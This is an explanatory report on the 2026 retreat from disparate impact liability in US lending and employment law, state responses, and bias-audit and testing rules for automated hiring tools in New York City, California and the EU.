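The lending change may matter most in practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reasoned that the credit statute has no language about effects, and that the old regulation had relied on the legislative history of 1976 amendments, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the bureau is contradicting 50 years of consistent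 authority from Congress, courts and regulators. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

Mortgage lenders gain less from the change than other lenders because the Fair Housing Act also covers home financing. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that disparate impact liability under that Act remains through court precedent even if the housing department (HUD) withdraws its regulations. A bank could therefore face a federal disparate impact claim over its mortgage model but have a new defence for its car-loan model.

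Some other agencies had more freedom because Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, the law on federally funded programmes. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* reported in July 2026 that the department had stopped treating disproportionate harm as discrimination unless it was intentional. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate impact cases.

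Illinois and New Jersey, by contrast, have acted to preserve or strengthen disparate impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade body. New Jersey's rules explain how the doctrine applies to automated hiring tools. Under these rules, a practice with a legitimate purpose can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same objective (JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* summarises them). Some states have also adopted the 1978 guidelines in their own law, as DCI Consulting notes, so the guidelines will remain in force there after a federal repeal.

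The federal government has also put pressure on states. In March 2026, 15 states and the District of Columbia sued HUD, alleging that it unlawfully required state and local agencies, as a condition of funding, to limit their enforcement of protections that go beyond federal law (National Law Review, *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement*, 2026).

### Does liability push employers towards racial balancing?

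The Justice Department argues that almost every job requirement affects some protected group more than others, so an employer afraid of being sued may adjust its decisions until the racial figures look right. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that the government can't pressure employers into discriminating either.

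*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. White candidates had done better than the others, and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself intentional discrimination, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a claim. In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia predicted a "war" between disparate impact and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. He suggested that disparate impact might survive as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination.

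The department adopts that suggestion and reinterprets each of the three steps accordingly. Claimants would have to show clearly that the practice itself caused the gap. The department would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and would let an employer justify a practice merely as rational or helpful. A claimant's alternative would have to work just as well at no greater cost, and the employer would win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were "reasonably debatable". By that standard, the version of the agency's model that leaves out changes of address would probably not count as an alternative, even though the six frauds it missed could be due to chance.

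Part of this reading is hard to reconcile with the statute. The opinion treats even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If groups A and B were racial groups of job applicants, an employer that chose a model because it had a smaller gap might then be discriminating. Yet under the third step, an employer can be liable for refusing an alternative with less impact. The department also added the words "equally effective", which the opinion takes from *Wards Cove*. The 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The department's reading has some earlier support, because four justices had used similar language in 1988, but they were not a majority.

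A group of former EEOC leaders published a reply on 1 July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they point out that Title VII has never been only about motive, because since 1964 it has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They add that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion, that the majority in *Ricci* had already resolved the conflict between the two kinds of claim, and that the department offers no evidence that employers are making race-based decisions under pressure.

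*Ricci* is evidence for both sides. New Haven made a decision based on race because it feared a lawsuit, as the department says employers will do. But New Haven lost, so employers have known since 2009 that discarding a test merely because of its racial results is illegal. The department acknowledges this but replies that employers still have an incentive to make such decisions. One case can't show how often they act on it. The vendor pymetrics rejected models until one had an impact ratio of at least 0.8, which shows that a vendor may design its product to meet a numerical threshold, though choosing between models is much milder than imposing a quota.

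The department's best practical point is that some employers will even out a test's results if that is cheaper than proving the test works. Under the guidelines, a validity study has between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on its type. Simpler validation rules would reduce the pressure to even out results while still requiring evidence that a test is useful. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair who also signed the reply, thinks in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law's basic question, whether a device measures what the job requires, suits automated screening well. An employer that can show its test does this may lawfully keep it despite unequal results, unless there is a less discriminatory alternative.

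The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied differently in September 2026. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and that disparate impact claims can also expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. They are right that Title VII is unchanged. They also call disparate impact liability constitutional, but that is for the courts to decide.

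In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on whether people who allege intentional discrimination through a neutral policy must show that it harmed their group disproportionately. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, allege that the admissions policy for four selective middle schools was designed to disadvantage Asian American children. The case was originally dismissed because those children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the case could affect employment law, although it concerns proof of intent and not Title VII's three steps.

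Private claimants and states can still bring cases despite the Justice Department opinion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. The opinion does not cover age discrimination. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over pursue a collective disparate impact claim against Workday, whose software screens job applications for many employers.

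### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which allows an employer to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The law requires this audit even if no one has complained. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate and reports the result as an impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The categories are men and women, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't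 require an employer to do anything about a bad result.

An audit that compares how often each group scores above the median can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 people in each group score above the median. The audit's impact ratio would be 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, of whom 150 are from the first group and 50 from the second, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

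Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and still publish its size and its selection or scoring rate. A percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to measure. An auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 from a pool of 100,000 applicants, even though that is enough people for a fairly precise estimate, but would have to include a group of 10 from a pool of 500, whose ratio would be very imprecise.

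Vendors can pool data from several employers in one audit. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling lets employers with few applicants comply, but it can hide gaps in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. Auditors aren't allowed to infer missing race or sex from names and addresses, so people who didn't answer appear only as a count of unknowns.

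Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors needs no audit.

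In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, didn't use such tools, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition.

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement suggests that the city wasn't finding violations either. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The fines are small,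 at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

### Testing rules in California and the EU

California encourages testing without requiring it. Its civil rights regulations on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025 and confirm that the state's discrimination law applies to these systems. In a discrimination case, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. A claimant can therefore cite an employer's failure to test or its failure to act on a gap it found. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which later auditors can use.

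The EU's AI Act directly requires bias checks, mainly by the companies that develop high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 10, developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Their technical documentation must cover potentially discriminatory impacts and the system's accuracy for the specific groups it will be used on.

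The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio, an error rate or a list of groups. Developers of systems for hiring, credit and benefits generally assess their own compliance, rather than undergoing the independent audit that New York requires. Like the impact assessments under Article 27, these duties now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a European claimant has to rely on the older law of indirect discrimination, which requires an organisation to justify a gap that someone else has found.
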